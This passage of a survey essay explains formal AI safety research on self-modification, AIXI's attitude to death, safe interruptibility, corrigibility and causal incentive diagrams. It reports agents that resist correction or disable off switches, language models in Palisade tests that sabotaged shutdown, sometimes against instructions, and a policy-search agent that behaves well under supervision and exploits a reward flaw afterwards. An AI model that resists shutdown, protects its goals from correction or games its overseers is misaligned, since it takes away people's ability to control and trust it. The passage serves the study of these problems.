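The gambit tempts an agent to give up its abilities, but an agent could also change its goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents would protect their goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found that this depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In their model, each action consists of a move in the world and a choice of any utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) to use from the next step on. They judge the result by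 the original function, assuming it expresses what the designers want.

In the theorists' example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets a certain command replace the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate the future and which policy it expects to follow.

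An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per move if it plays on normally, but after the rewrite it would play carelessly and earn 0.1 per move from the next move on. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant reward per move has a total discounted value of ten times that reward.

| Agent | Utility function it scores the future with | Policy it expects to act | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting |
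| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either, with the same result | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it will have then | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites itself because the new function will give every position the maximum score. The ignorant agent calculates as if it would go on playing as before, so the command makes no difference to its total, and it might use the command by accident. It might damage its own circuits for the same reason. The realistic agent counts 0.5 for the present move, then adds the results of a careless successor's play, discounted by one step and scored by its current function. Those results are poor, so it does not use the command.

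Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal realistic agent adopts only successors that are also optimal by its original utility function. If a proposed successor would act worse after even one possible observation, adopting it would lower the expected total utility, because every observation has a nonzero probability. An optimal policy therefore won't adopt it, and the same argument applies to each later successor. Hibbard had proved in 2012 only that at least one optimal agent doesn't modify itself, which is also true of ignorant agents. The new theorem allows harmless changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way, and designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification.

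The theorem covers the utility function but not the information that goes into it. If the chess agent's original function counts reward, then hacking the chess program to report wins scores well by that function. A realistic agent can therefore still use a delusion box. The theorem also applies when the designers have given the agent the wrong goal, so the agent will resist having that goal corrected, a problem that Orseau and others took up in their work on interruption. An agent that is meant to learn its goals from people may modify itself to stop learning, and one that is meant to explore may remove its own exploration because exploring reduces its reward.

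Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each change to itself will do. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) had examined how hard it is to predict those effects for agents that accept a change only after finding a proof about what it will do. If the agent's rules for reasoning about its successors are too strong, they become inconsistent and it may accept obviously bad changes, but if they are too weak, it cannot accept obviously good ones. Kumar's project on self-improving agents addressed the same problem.

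### Death as missing probability

Some of the programs that AIXI weighs as candidate worlds run forever without printing another observation, and no general method can identify them in advance. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. The agent chooses each action after receiving an observation, so if none comes, it never acts again. If a candidate world gives one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other possible observation 0.3, the chance of death at that step is 0.1.

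They proved that, for an agent that maximises reward, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. Nobody has to program in that zero, because the agent's expected total only includes futures in which it receives a reward, and death therefore adds nothing.

The agent's attitude to death depends on the scale of its rewards. For example, an agent that knows its world has ten steps left might have to choose between earning 0.4 per step by staying safe and taking an action that kills it immediately.

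| Range of rewards | Total if it stays alive | Total if it dies now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 0 |
| −1 to 0, after subtracting 1 from each reward | 10 × (−0.6) = −6 | 0 |

The agent avoids death on the first scale and seeks it on the second. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally has no effect on an agent's choices, because every option loses the same amount. But a dead agent receives no rewards, so the subtraction doesn't change the value of dying. If the designers modelled death as a state whose reward moved with the others, dying now would be worth −10 on the second scale and the agent would stay alive. Martin and colleagues proved more generally that an agent that knows its world avoids certain death if no reward is negative, and takes any action that is certain to kill it if all rewards are negative.

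AIXI can come to underestimate its risk of dying, because it learns from what it observes and can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts out thinking that two worlds are equally likely, a safe one and one that kills it with a probability of 10% at every step. Its chance of surviving 20 steps in the risky world is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. After 20 steps alive, it therefore puts the odds of being in the risky world at about 0.12 to 1, and its chance of dying at the next step at about 1%. If it is in the risky world, the true figure is still 10%. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate goes to zero over time even when the world is dangerous. This applies only to the actions the agent takes, so an agent that never steps off a cliff doesn't change its estimate that the fall would kill it.

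Martin and colleagues proposed using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough to find a way, instead of improving itself until people could no longer control it. Other tripwires depend on a condition that the agent must not violate, which a clever agent may find a way around, but here the agent has no reason to look for one. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a safe way to self-destruct is hard. The scheme also fails if the agent's model assigns a sufficiently negative reward to being switched off.

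### Do the results apply to real agents?

No computer can run the agents in these proofs. A real system considers only a tiny number of possibilities, makes mistakes in its plans, and may never discover a bug in a chess interface. Martin and colleagues warn that computable agents may behave in ways their analysis misses. Orseau and Ring say in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an agent built exactly to AIXI's definition would compute forever and never act.

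The theorists gave several reasons for studying idealized agents. Ring and Orseau wrote that only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, which makes it useful for studying the limits of computable ones. Everitt and colleagues treated perfect rationality as the point that agents approach as they become more intelligent. Martin and colleagues added that researchers who want to control general agents before any exist can only study properties that don't depend on how the agents are built. Orseau went further and told MIRI that approximating AIXI was a plausible way to build AGI, because it mainly requires good, simple models of the world and some planning.

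The inequality for the delusion box uses only probabilities and expected rewards, so it applies to any agent that plans for reward and has found a way to set it. The calculation about death likewise applies to any planner that gives no value to anything after its run ends, even though the missing probability occurs only in universal AI. But neither result shows that a trained system plans for reward. Training reinforces behaviour that earned reward in the past, and only experiments can show whether the resulting system has reward as its goal.

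The reassuring theorem about realistic agents transfers less well. Everitt and colleagues argue that it also covers less capable agents, because those agents have fewer opportunities to modify themselves. But the proof requires an optimal choice at every step, and less capable agents make more mistakes about the effects of a change. An agent that misjudges one change may replace itself with a successor that has different goals and no reason to change back.

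AIXI is also a poor model of an agent that seeks more computing power. Its own computing power is already unlimited, so a faster chip or a calculator would be useless to it.

### Agents inside their environment

In their 2012 paper on embedded intelligence, Orseau and Ring tried to remove the unrealistic separation between the agent and its world. They first put the agent's code and memory inside the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment determines which policy it actually gets. For instance, people could update the code, or an accident could damage it. AIXI cannot predict such changes to itself even in principle. As Orseau told MIRI, though, it can predict that a falling anvil would destroy its sensors and limbs and so end its rewards, as long as its "brain" stays outside the world.

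Orseau and Ring then had the environment do the agent's computing as well. The agent becomes a string of bits, up to some maximum length, that its programmers place in the world at the start. The best agent is the string with the highest expected utility from then on. They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and it scores 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can drift in and destroy the heart, so the best patch may have to detect them and respond. The rules of the grid determine everything the patch does after the start, and Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers make a genuine choice.

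Embedding an agent in its environment also weakens the guarantees that can be made about it. If the environment can read the agent's code, then for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No reward-seeking agent can therefore match all others in every environment, even in the long run. In a separate paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) let the environment alter the agent's memory and found environments in which only random behaviour is optimal. AIXI, by contrast, never needs to act at random.

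Some critics objected that the framework was so general that it lost the essence of an agent, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. Orseau told MIRI that the real world has the same problem, since an AGI that copies itself and splits across many machines is hard to identify as a single agent. Others worried that the framework was too difficult to use, and he replied, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter wrote that the most extreme version seems to include every problem of embedded agents but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Their criticism is fair, because the definition specifies which agent is best but gives little idea of how it would behave, whereas the simpler delusion box model made definite predictions.

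Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI in which the agent and its candidate worlds share a reflective oracle. This version also helps with the objection about computability. A program can approximate one such oracle, and therefore the agent, more and more closely the longer it runs. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how the agent would treat improving itself, since the agent still has unlimited computing power.

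They also partly repaired the simpler variant, which predicts its own actions along with its observations. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent learns any deterministic computable world, even when an adversary chooses its actions. But rescaling also removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death, so the repaired agent can no longer represent its death that way.

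In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, including Hutter, studied what happens when several agents predict themselves as part of the world. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI. Each copy scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Under classical game theory, each copy should defect because defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does, so both end up with 1. An agent that predicts its own actions treats its choice as evidence about its copy's choice. It expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

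Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for simple worlds leads to this kind of reasoning, since a world with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different agents. They expect the effect wherever several AIs come from the same base model, and present it as a new route to cooperation. Whether such cooperation is good for anyone else depends on what the copies cooperate on, since cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, means that two suspects keep quiet under questioning.

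## How can an agent be stopped without learning to resist?

A learning robot is usually easy to stop, but it keeps learning afterwards. If each stop reduces its reward, it may learn to avoid the situations in which people stop it, or to disable its off switch. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked which learning methods have this problem and how to fix it.

Their example is a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so it earns a reward of 1 per box, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, and the robot earns 0. Ignoring the step it takes to walk out, a trip earns 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from its rewards will learn to sort instead. The designers chose the right rewards, but their shutdowns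 biased the robot toward sorting.

Deleting the rescues from the robot's experience, which seems the obvious fix, can introduce another bias. Suppose a robot's shortcut runs past a cliff, the robot slips on half its trips there, and an operator stops it whenever it slips. If the designers delete those trips, every remaining trip along the shortcut ends well, and the robot will overrate the shortcut.

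Armstrong had been working for some years on a different idea, making an AI indifferent to being stopped. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint that it is turning against people. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to remove its reason to do so. By 2015 he had proposed giving the agent a "compensatory reward" to make up for what it loses when interrupted. That dealt with a single interruption, but he and Orseau wanted an agent that people could stop repeatedly while it learned.

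### Interruption as a change of policy

In the warehouse, the shutdown is part of the robot's environment and follows going outside, so the robot learns that going outside earns little reward. Orseau and Armstrong instead make the robot switch temporarily to another policy. When it rains, the robot walks back in as if it had chosen to, and earns 0 for doing so. Its estimate of the value of carrying a box need not change.

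An interruption scheme has three parts. A function $I(h)$ of the history $h$ determines whether to interrupt, for example because a sensor detects the edge of a cliff or an operator sends a signal by remote control. An interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$ determines what the agent does then, such as stepping back or standing still. Finally, a number $\theta_t$ between 0 and 1 sets how reliably the agent obeys at time $t$. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, it chooses action $a$ with probability

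$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{INT}(a\mid h) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

If someone has pressed the button, so that $I(h)=1$, and $\theta_t$ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and its own policy otherwise. The value of $\theta_t$ is part of the agent's program and does not depend on how often people press the button.

An agent that always obeyed interruptions in some situation would never see the results of its own choices there, and might never learn the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent sometimes ignore its stop button, and require only that $\theta_t$, the probability that it obeys an interruption at step $t$, approaches 1. One of their schedules is $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, for a constant $c'$ of at most 1. With $c'=1$, the agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, which is poor for an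 emergency stop. A smaller $c'$ makes the agent more obedient from the start but slows its exploration.

An agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns under interruptions would eventually do as well as the best possible policy, supposing that the interruptions stopped. Let $h_{<t}$ be the history that the interrupted agent has produced before time $t$, $V^{*}$ the best value available from there, and $V^{\pi}$ the value of continuing with the agent's own policy, uninterrupted. The condition is

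$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^{*}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\bigr] = 0.$$

For every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{INT}$, the condition must hold under some schedule in which $\theta_t$ approaches 1. A weaker version requires only that the average shortfall goes to zero. The two versions are Lattimore and Hutter's two forms of asymptotic optimality, applied to a history with interruptions.

The agent should therefore act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have done so. For example, engineers training a Mars rover on Earth can fetch it when it strays out of bounds, but nobody will do that on Mars, so the rover shouldn't learn to rely on being fetched.

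### A counterexample with two states

Orseau and Armstrong show that ordinary reward maximisation fails this test, using a world with two states. In the first state, action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action $a$ gives 1 and moves it to the second state. In the second state, $a$ gives 1 and $b$ gives 0. An interruption can occur only in the second state, where it forces the agent to take $b$. The discount factor is 0.5, so a constant reward per step has a total value of twice that reward.

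Without interruptions, always taking $a$ is worth 2 and always taking $b$ in the first state is worth 1.8, so the agent should take $a$. Now suppose that an interruption succeeds half the time. Taking $a$ earns 1 at once, 0.5 on average at the next step, and at most 1 at every step after that:

$$1 + 0.5\times 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5} = 1.75.$$

Since 1.75 is less than 1.8, an agent that maximises the reward it will actually get stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. It then always falls 0.2 short of the best it could do without interruptions. More reliable interruptions make the problem worse, because the limit of 1.75 falls towards 1.5 as $\theta_t$ approaches 1.

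Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard RL methods, treat this case differently. Each keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ of the estimated long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the method moves the entry for $(s,a)$ slightly towards a target, which is the reward $r$ just received plus the discounted value of an action in the next state $s'$. The methods differ in which next action they use in the target.

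| Method | Target | Next action used | Value of $a$ in the first state as $\theta_t$ approaches 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ | The best one in the table | 2 |
| Sarsa | $r+\gamma Q(s',a_{t+1})$ | The one the agent actually takes | At most 1.5 |
| Safe Sarsa | $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$ | One drawn from the agent's own policy, as if uninterrupted | 2 |

Sarsa learns on-policy, so its estimates include the forced actions, and in the two-state world it learns to stay where it is. Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, changes only the next action in the update target. The agent still obeys the interruption, but it updates its estimates as if it had continued to follow its own policy.

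The proof for Q-learning is short because earlier researchers had already shown when the algorithm finds the best policy. It does so if the world has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and reduces the size of its updates at a suitable rate. Interruptions change how often the agent tries an action but not what it learns from each try, so the proof only has to show that the agent still explores enough. If it explores at random with probability $c/\sqrt n$ on its $n$th visit to a state, and ignores interruptions with probability $c'/\sqrt n$, the chance of both is $cc'/n$. The sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit, so the agent never stops trying any action.

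### A universal agent that people can interrupt

In the real world, an agent can't always get back to where it started, so Orseau and Armstrong asked whether an agent that can learn any computable world could also be safely interruptible. They also wanted a counterexample to Omohundro and Bostrom's warning that a superintelligent agent might resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

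Safe interruptibility requires asymptotic optimality, which AIXI, the natural candidate, lacks even without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong instead used Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent. It goes through a fixed list of all deterministic computable worlds and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. It also takes occasional runs of random actions, which last $\log t$ steps at time $t$.

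The original agent starts a run of exploration with probability $1/t$. Orseau and Armstrong raised this to about $1/\sqrt t$, because at the original rate the agent's probability of obeying an interruption would have had to rise extremely slowly, as $\theta_t = 1-1/\log\log t$. After a million steps, the agent would still ignore 38% of interruptions, compared with 7% at the new rate.

They then proved that the modified agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. The agent moves down its list whenever its current candidate world stops fitting the history, but it can never pass the true world, which always fits, so it must eventually settle on some candidate. Suppose this candidate leads it to act noticeably worse than it could for a share of the time that does not shrink to zero. At each such moment, some sequence of actions would reveal the difference between the candidate and the true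 world within a fixed number of steps. The agent's runs of exploration eventually last longer than that, and infinitely many of them are not interrupted and happen to follow a revealing sequence. The agent would then have dropped the candidate, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on it.

This part of the work depends heavily on Hutter's group. Of the 20 works that Orseau and Armstrong cite, Hutter wrote or co-wrote four, which are his 2005 book, two papers with Lattimore and the paper with Leike on bad priors. Orseau wrote or co-wrote two more, on AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal and on the delusion box, but the convergence results for Q-learning and Sarsa came from mainstream RL research. Orseau and Armstrong also corrected a minor mistake in one of Lattimore and Hutter's lemmas.

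The theorem shows that an agent can learn to act optimally in every deterministic computable world without learning to resist interruption. But Orseau and Armstrong built this agent to plan as if the interruptions would stop, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent without that feature would accept shutdown.

### The "big red button"

In June 2016 the press covered the paper as a story about an off switch. Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* described it as a way to interrupt AI and stop it from causing harm. In Newsweek's headline the button might save the world, and in Wired's a "killswitch" would prevent an AI uprising. The phrase "big red button" came from the paper's abstract, in which an operator sometimes has to press it. But Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the button existed and studied what an agent learns from it. Business Insider's article explained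 this below its headline, and the University of Oxford's own notice, Pickles's *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, also described the work as a problem about learning.

The next year, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, called the description in the headlines misleading in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, because installing a kill switch "is no technical challenge". That is true of a robot in a laboratory but less so of software that runs in data centres. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that US authorities could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They would first have to find the hardware, and in two recent cases on-site backup power kept data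 centres running when the grid connection failed.

### What the theorem leaves open

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have given the agent the correct reward. If the reward is wrong, a safely interruptible agent converges on the best policy for the wrong reward and returns to it whenever people stop interrupting it. It also doesn't learn from the interruptions. If a robot's reward doesn't count damage to walls, stopping the robot every time it scrapes one won't teach it to avoid scraping them. People would still have to notice the pattern and change the reward.

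The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it gives no number of steps after which the effect of interruptions is small. It requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which no real robot can do.

Orseau and Armstrong wrote that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down whatever it is carrying just beforehand. A robot that plans as if nobody will ever interrupt it again won't do this.

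They also left open the methods known as policy search, which adjust the policy directly according to the reward it earns and need no table of action values. Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt later answered part of this question at DeepMind in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). The paper covers any situation in which the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose, including when a supervisor inspects the whole policy before allowing it to act. Q-learning still ignores the modification because the equation it solves contains no term for it. Policy search that uses only total reward instead finds whatever policy earns the most once the modifications have had their effect.

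They demonstrated the difference with an agent that chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In the simulation, completing the task pays 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward pays 1. In reality, completing pays 2 and exploiting pays 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation, and if it exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task at a cost of 3. The methods learned the same policies in each of 100 training runs:

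| Method | Task chosen | Behaviour in the simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning and Safe Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies (policy search) | Real | Completes the task | Exploits | 3 |

Policy search produced an agent that behaves well during testing and cheats afterwards. Doing the real task without cheating would have earned a reward of 2. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the best ones to have, because the supervisor can easily see their attempts to exploit the flaw.

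The same division appeared in a small test world with an off switch, where Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch and the other two methods did not. One of those two, Safe Sarsa, is an on-policy method, so on-policy learning cannot be the cause of the resistance. Resistance depends instead on whether the learning target takes account of the executed actions. Ignoring the off switch has a drawback, because an agent that ignores every change to its actions will also ignore damage to itself. In another test, the two methods that ignored the switch walked over a bottle of whisky that made their later moves partly random, while Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it.

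### Several agents learning together

Safe interruptibility fails when agents learn from one another. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Both cars get a reward for speed and a penalty for driving too close. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam can still take control of his car, but he no longer dares to brake, even on a snowy road. Making each car safely interruptible on its own would not help, because Bob's car treats Adam's braking as part of the traffic.

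Several agents learning together may never reach an optimal policy, so El Mhamdi and colleagues dropped optimality from the definition. They require only that the agents keep exploring everything and that interruptions don't affect how an agent updates its estimates after a given state and action. Q-learning agents can satisfy this if they see everyone's actions, but not if they see only their own. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. The second agent currently prefers 1 and chooses 0 only when exploring, which happens 10% of the time. If interruptions force it to choose 1 on nine steps out of ten, it chooses 0 only 1% of the time. The first agent then almost never earns a reward for choosing 0, and it cannot tell why because it doesn't see the second agent's actions.

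The remedy is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and have them all discard that step. In the cliff example, deleting interrupted trips misled the robot because the operator stepped in depending on how the trip had gone. Here the interruption depends only on the state before the agents act, and El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that discarding the step then leaves the remaining experience unbiased. Their guarantee covers only single updates, and interruptions can still lead a group of agents to one stable outcome rather than another. They also left neural networks to future work, warning that a network might learn too much from the states that interruptions push the agents into.

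### Corrigibility

Interruption is one part of a larger problem that Armstrong had already worked on with MIRI. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. At a minimum, it must tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new agents it builds must be corrigible too.

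They studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should neither prevent people from pressing it nor provoke them to. Any agents it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal. A natural design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button, and a separate utility for shutting down if someone does.

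The difficulty is choosing how large to make that second utility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal goal is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with a probability of 50%. By giving up 1 of that 10, the agent can lower the probability to 10% or raise it to 90%.

| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing unlikely | Make pressing likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
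| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

An agent that values shutdown too little hinders the programmers, while one that values it too much tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. It leaves the button alone only when it values shutting down and continuing equally. This is Armstrong's indifference idea again, but none of the designs that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements. They also rejected adding penalties for deception, because an agent with a reason to deceive would search for ways around them, and argued that designers should remove the reason instead.

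According to MIRI, utility indifference makes an agent indifferent to changes in its goals, while safe interruptibility makes it indifferent to changes in its policy. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, calls interruptibility a subproblem of corrigibility, which requires much more. A safely interruptible robot has no reason to cut the wire to its stop button in order to keep working, but if the wire lies across its best route, it also has no reason to avoid cutting it or to repair it afterwards. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would both protect the wire and repair it. Nayebi (2026) restates their list of requirements as a safety target that avoids having to specify all human values.

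### Language models and shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, also tested whether language models resist shutdown. In its test, a model works through a series of maths problems and learns partway that asking for the next one will shut it down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several leading models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some did so even when told not to, in one case 97% of the time. Other models rarely did, and the results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

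In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and thought the instructions were to blame. The model's reasoning showed it trying to finish a task that the user had also set. When the instructions put shutdown first and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 trials, even when told that a newer model would replace it. A commenter objected that this shows only that explicit instructions outweigh the reasoning for resistance, which may remain. This is a good objection, since nobody can write instructions for every situation. But the test can't settle the matter, because a model that was only trying to finish its maths problems would behave in the same way.

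In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that Schlatter and colleagues did not test a case in which carrying on would do serious harm, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. He counts Orseau and Armstrong's theorem among the formal results against the view that shutdown is hard to achieve, and a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna (also of the early DeepMind team) and Janos Kramar among those for it.

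Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. They consider a new situation in which an agent can shut down or go to a state it can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, swapping the rewards of those two outcomes turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it. At most half of the functions therefore favour shutdown, and the share falls as the number of alternatives grows. Thorstad replies that trained models carry lessons over to new situations, so the possible reward functions are not equally likely. His reply weakens the argument considerably, but it does not establish which lessons about shutdown a given model has learned.

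The theorem has little direct bearing on these models. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a switch in the agent's policy, but a language model reads about its shutdown in a message, as part of the information about its task. Their theorem also concerns what an agent learns from repeated interruptions, whereas these models were already disposed to resist before the test. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggests that this resistance may come from training, which teaches models to get around obstacles to their objectives. Developers mostly do this training with policy-gradient methods, a form of policy search, which is one of the cases Orseau and Armstrong left open. Langlois and Everitt tested evolution strategies, which work differently, but their analysis suggests that a training run that scores a shutdown as a failed task may favour policies that avoid shutdown.

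"Interruptible" has since acquired other meanings. OpenAI uses "interruptibility" for the ability to turn an agent off, regardless of what the agent learns from it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) uses "interruptible" for an agent that can adapt when a user adds to, revises or withdraws a request partway through a web task. The six models in that study often continued with outdated assumptions. Such an agent has to change its plans in response to the interruption, while a safely interruptible agent in Orseau and Armstrong's sense must learn as if the interruption had never happened.

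## How can one tell what an agent has an incentive to do?

The theorists built a new mathematical model and proved a new theorem for each of three problems: delusion boxes, self-modification and interruption. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, DeepMind's Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) published a more general method. They showed how to draw an agent's situation as a graph and read its possible incentives from the arrows, without knowing any probabilities. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) refined the method in *Agent Incentives* and added two kinds of incentive. Legg and Ortega co-wrote both papers.

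### The diagram

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows, where an arrow means that the first node directly affects the second. The arrows may not form a loop. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, and a utility node for a quantity it tries to maximise. Chance nodes, which the 2021 paper calls structure nodes, stand for everything else. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses.

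The main safety example from 2021 is a recommender, a program that chooses which posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want it to find posts that suit the user, without pushing the user towards extreme opinions to make their clicks more predictable.

| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original opinions | Chance | None |
| Model of opinions | Chance | Original opinions |
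| Posts shown | Decision | Model of opinions |
| Influenced opinions | Chance | Original opinions, posts shown |
| Clicks | Utility | Influenced opinions, posts shown |

The diagram doesn't show how strong these effects are, so this example uses invented numbers. All users start out moderate, but half are persuadable. Moderate users click on 40 of every 100 neutral posts and 30 of every 100 provocative ones. Provocative posts polarise the persuadable users, who then click on 70 of every 100 provocative posts. The recommender's model labels each user persuadable or settled, and is right 80% of the time. The best policy for getting clicks is to show provocative posts to users labelled persuadable, which gets 62 clicks per 100 posts, and neutral posts to the others, which gets 40, for an average of 51.

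### Four kinds of incentive

A variable has value of information if the agent could score higher by learning it before deciding. Here, a recommender that knew for certain who was persuadable would average 55 clicks instead of 51. In the graphical test, one adds an arrow from the variable to the decision and checks whether the variable could still give information about a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.

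The rules for answering this, called d-separation, come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. Information can travel along a chain of arrows in either direction, or between two effects of a common cause, unless the agent already knows a node along the way. A node where two arrows meet blocks information unless the agent knows that node or one of its effects. For example, burglars and earthquakes are unrelated, but if an alarm has gone off, news of a small earthquake makes a burglar less likely. In the recommender's diagram, original opinions affect clicks through influenced opinions, which the agent doesn't observe, so original opinions pass the test. The test doesn't apply to influenced opinions, because they come after the decision.

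A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would sometimes decide differently when that variable changed. The test is to delete the arrows into the decision from observations that are useless by the previous test, then check whether a chain of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision. If one does, a response incentive is possible. In the recommender's diagram, such a chain runs from original opinions through the model to the posts. With the numbers above, making a settled user persuadable raises the chance of provocative posts from 20% to 80%.

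Everitt and colleagues used a second example to distinguish these two incentives. A university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school, and an applicant's race affects which school they attended. Race has no value of information, because it doesn't help predict the grade once the school is known. But race has a response incentive, because it affects the prediction through the school. If the university removes the school from the data, the response incentive disappears, although a predictor that learned an applicant's race would now use it. A response incentive can also be desirable, as when an AI system responds to its shutdown button.

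A variable has value of control if the agent could score higher by also setting that variable. The test is to look in the same pruned diagram for a chain of arrows from the variable to a utility node. In the recommender example, every node except the decision has such a chain. Making every user persuadable from the start would raise the average to 70 clicks, and making the model perfectly accurate would raise it to 55.

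However, the recommender cannot change what users thought before they first used it. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois, Everitt and Legg pointed out that the 2019 paper had therefore overstated what shapes an agent's behaviour by calling value of control an "intervention incentive". This led to the instrumental control incentive, which covers only variables that the agent can influence as a means to its goal. The test is whether a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node.

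The formal definition compares two expected utilities. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if the variable $X$ took the value it would have had under some decision $d$, while everything else followed from the decision the agent actually made. An instrumental control incentive on $X$ exists, given the observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

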